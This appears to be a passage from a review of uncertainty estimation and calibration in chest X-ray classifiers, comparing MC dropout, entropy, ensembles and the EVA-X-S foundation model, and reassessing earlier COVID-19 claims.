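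Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, used labels that radiologists had graded directly for eight findings on X-rays from a hospital in Aachen. They trained a vision transformer on ten training sets ranging from about 138 to 137,593 images, with dropout active in all transformer layers. More training images reduced the spread between runs at every stage of training, as expected of epistemic uncertainty. With every training set size, the spread rose again once the network began to overfit.

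On 500 test cases, the distance of a single prediction from 0.5 detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the spread across 30 MC dropout runs per image raised this to 0.77, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.014 to 0.033. This gain is small for the extra computation.

Hauke and colleagues also gave the scores to an AI agent built on GPT-5.1, which had to accept each prediction or order another check. The agent used the raw scores poorly. With a simple warning flag, it accepted wrong predictions on 2.7% of the more uncertain findings instead of 8.5%. It also ordered checks on 84% of those findings instead of 66%, so part of the improvement came from accepting fewer predictions.

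MC dropout does not always add information. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used PadChest, a Spanish collection, to test a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. Entropy from a single run detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.856 for MC dropout and 0.751 for an ensemble. Dropout at a rate of 5% affected only a small added part of the model, and the runs hardly differed.

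### An ensemble or a foundation model

A hospital with a fixed budget could run several ordinary networks or one network pretrained on many X-rays. Seelaboyina and Khan compared five networks pretrained on everyday photographs with EVA-X-S, a foundation model pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. They selected every model using validation images and tested it on the official test set.

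They used two training recipes. One gave rare findings extra weight in a focal loss, and the other used plain cross-entropy.

| Model | Training loss | AUC | ECE | Time per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Weighted | 0.808 | 0.390 | 0.40 ms | 7 million |
| DenseNet-121 | Plain | 0.805 | 0.014 | 0.40 ms | 7 million |
| Five networks averaged | Weighted | 0.814 | 0.397 | 1.81 ms | 217 million |
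| Five networks averaged | Plain | 0.817 | 0.013 | 1.81 ms | 217 million |
| EVA-X-S | Weighted | 0.798 | 0.378 | 0.23 ms | 22 million |
| EVA-X-S | Plain | 0.828 | 0.012 | 0.23 ms | 22 million |

With the plain loss, the foundation model, EVA-X-S, beat the ensemble using about an eighth of the computing time, and adding the five networks to it did not help. With the weighted loss, the ensemble did better. EVA-X-S also had a data advantage because its pretraining included unlabelled images from ChestX-ray14, although its developers say they left out the test images.

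The calibration results depend almost entirely on the loss, because class weights like Ghoshal and Tucker's inflate the probabilities of rare classes. Here a finding present in 5% of images gets a weight of 19, so an image with a 5% chance of having it gets a predicted probability of about 50%. All the networks make the same error, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Recalibrating each network on validation images before averaging cut the ensemble's ECE from 0.397 to 0.013.

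Laksara and Thayasivam's ECE of 0.073 is not strong compared with these results, where a single DenseNet-121 with a plain loss had an ECE of 0.014, though the test images differ. Their higher AUC (0.856) does not show that their ensemble is better, since Seelaboyina and Khan found that every system scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the official test set than on patients held out from the training list.

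### Which COVID-19 findings hold

In the large collections, uncertainty is also higher on average for wrong predictions. But a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one only about three times in four, far from the nearly perfect order that a correlation of 0.99 suggests. The large collections also confirm that averaging several networks makes diagnoses slightly more accurate. The gain over the best single network was 0.005 to 0.006 in AUC, much less than the "drastic" improvement that Abdar and colleagues described.

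Results on MIMIC-CXR support Asgharnezhad and colleagues' preference for ensembles over MC dropout, but results on PadChest do not. The comparison on ChestX-ray14 cannot settle the question because its reported ECE is impossible.

Networks trained on these collections do not reach the very high accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. With tens of thousands of training images, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.72 in Laksara and Thayasivam's ensemble and 0.70 in one version of Seelaboyina and Khan's. Label errors account for some of the gap, but both AUCs are much closer to the 0.78 of the network trained on the Henry Ford COVID-19 images than to the 1.00 of the one trained on COVIDx.

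Researchers cannot use these data to test how a network handles an infected patient whose lungs look clear. The labels come from reports on the X-rays, not laboratory tests, so an illness that does not show on the image will often be labelled absent. Nor can they test whether uncertainty would reveal a network that recognises hospitals instead of disease, because patients with and without each finding come from the same institution.
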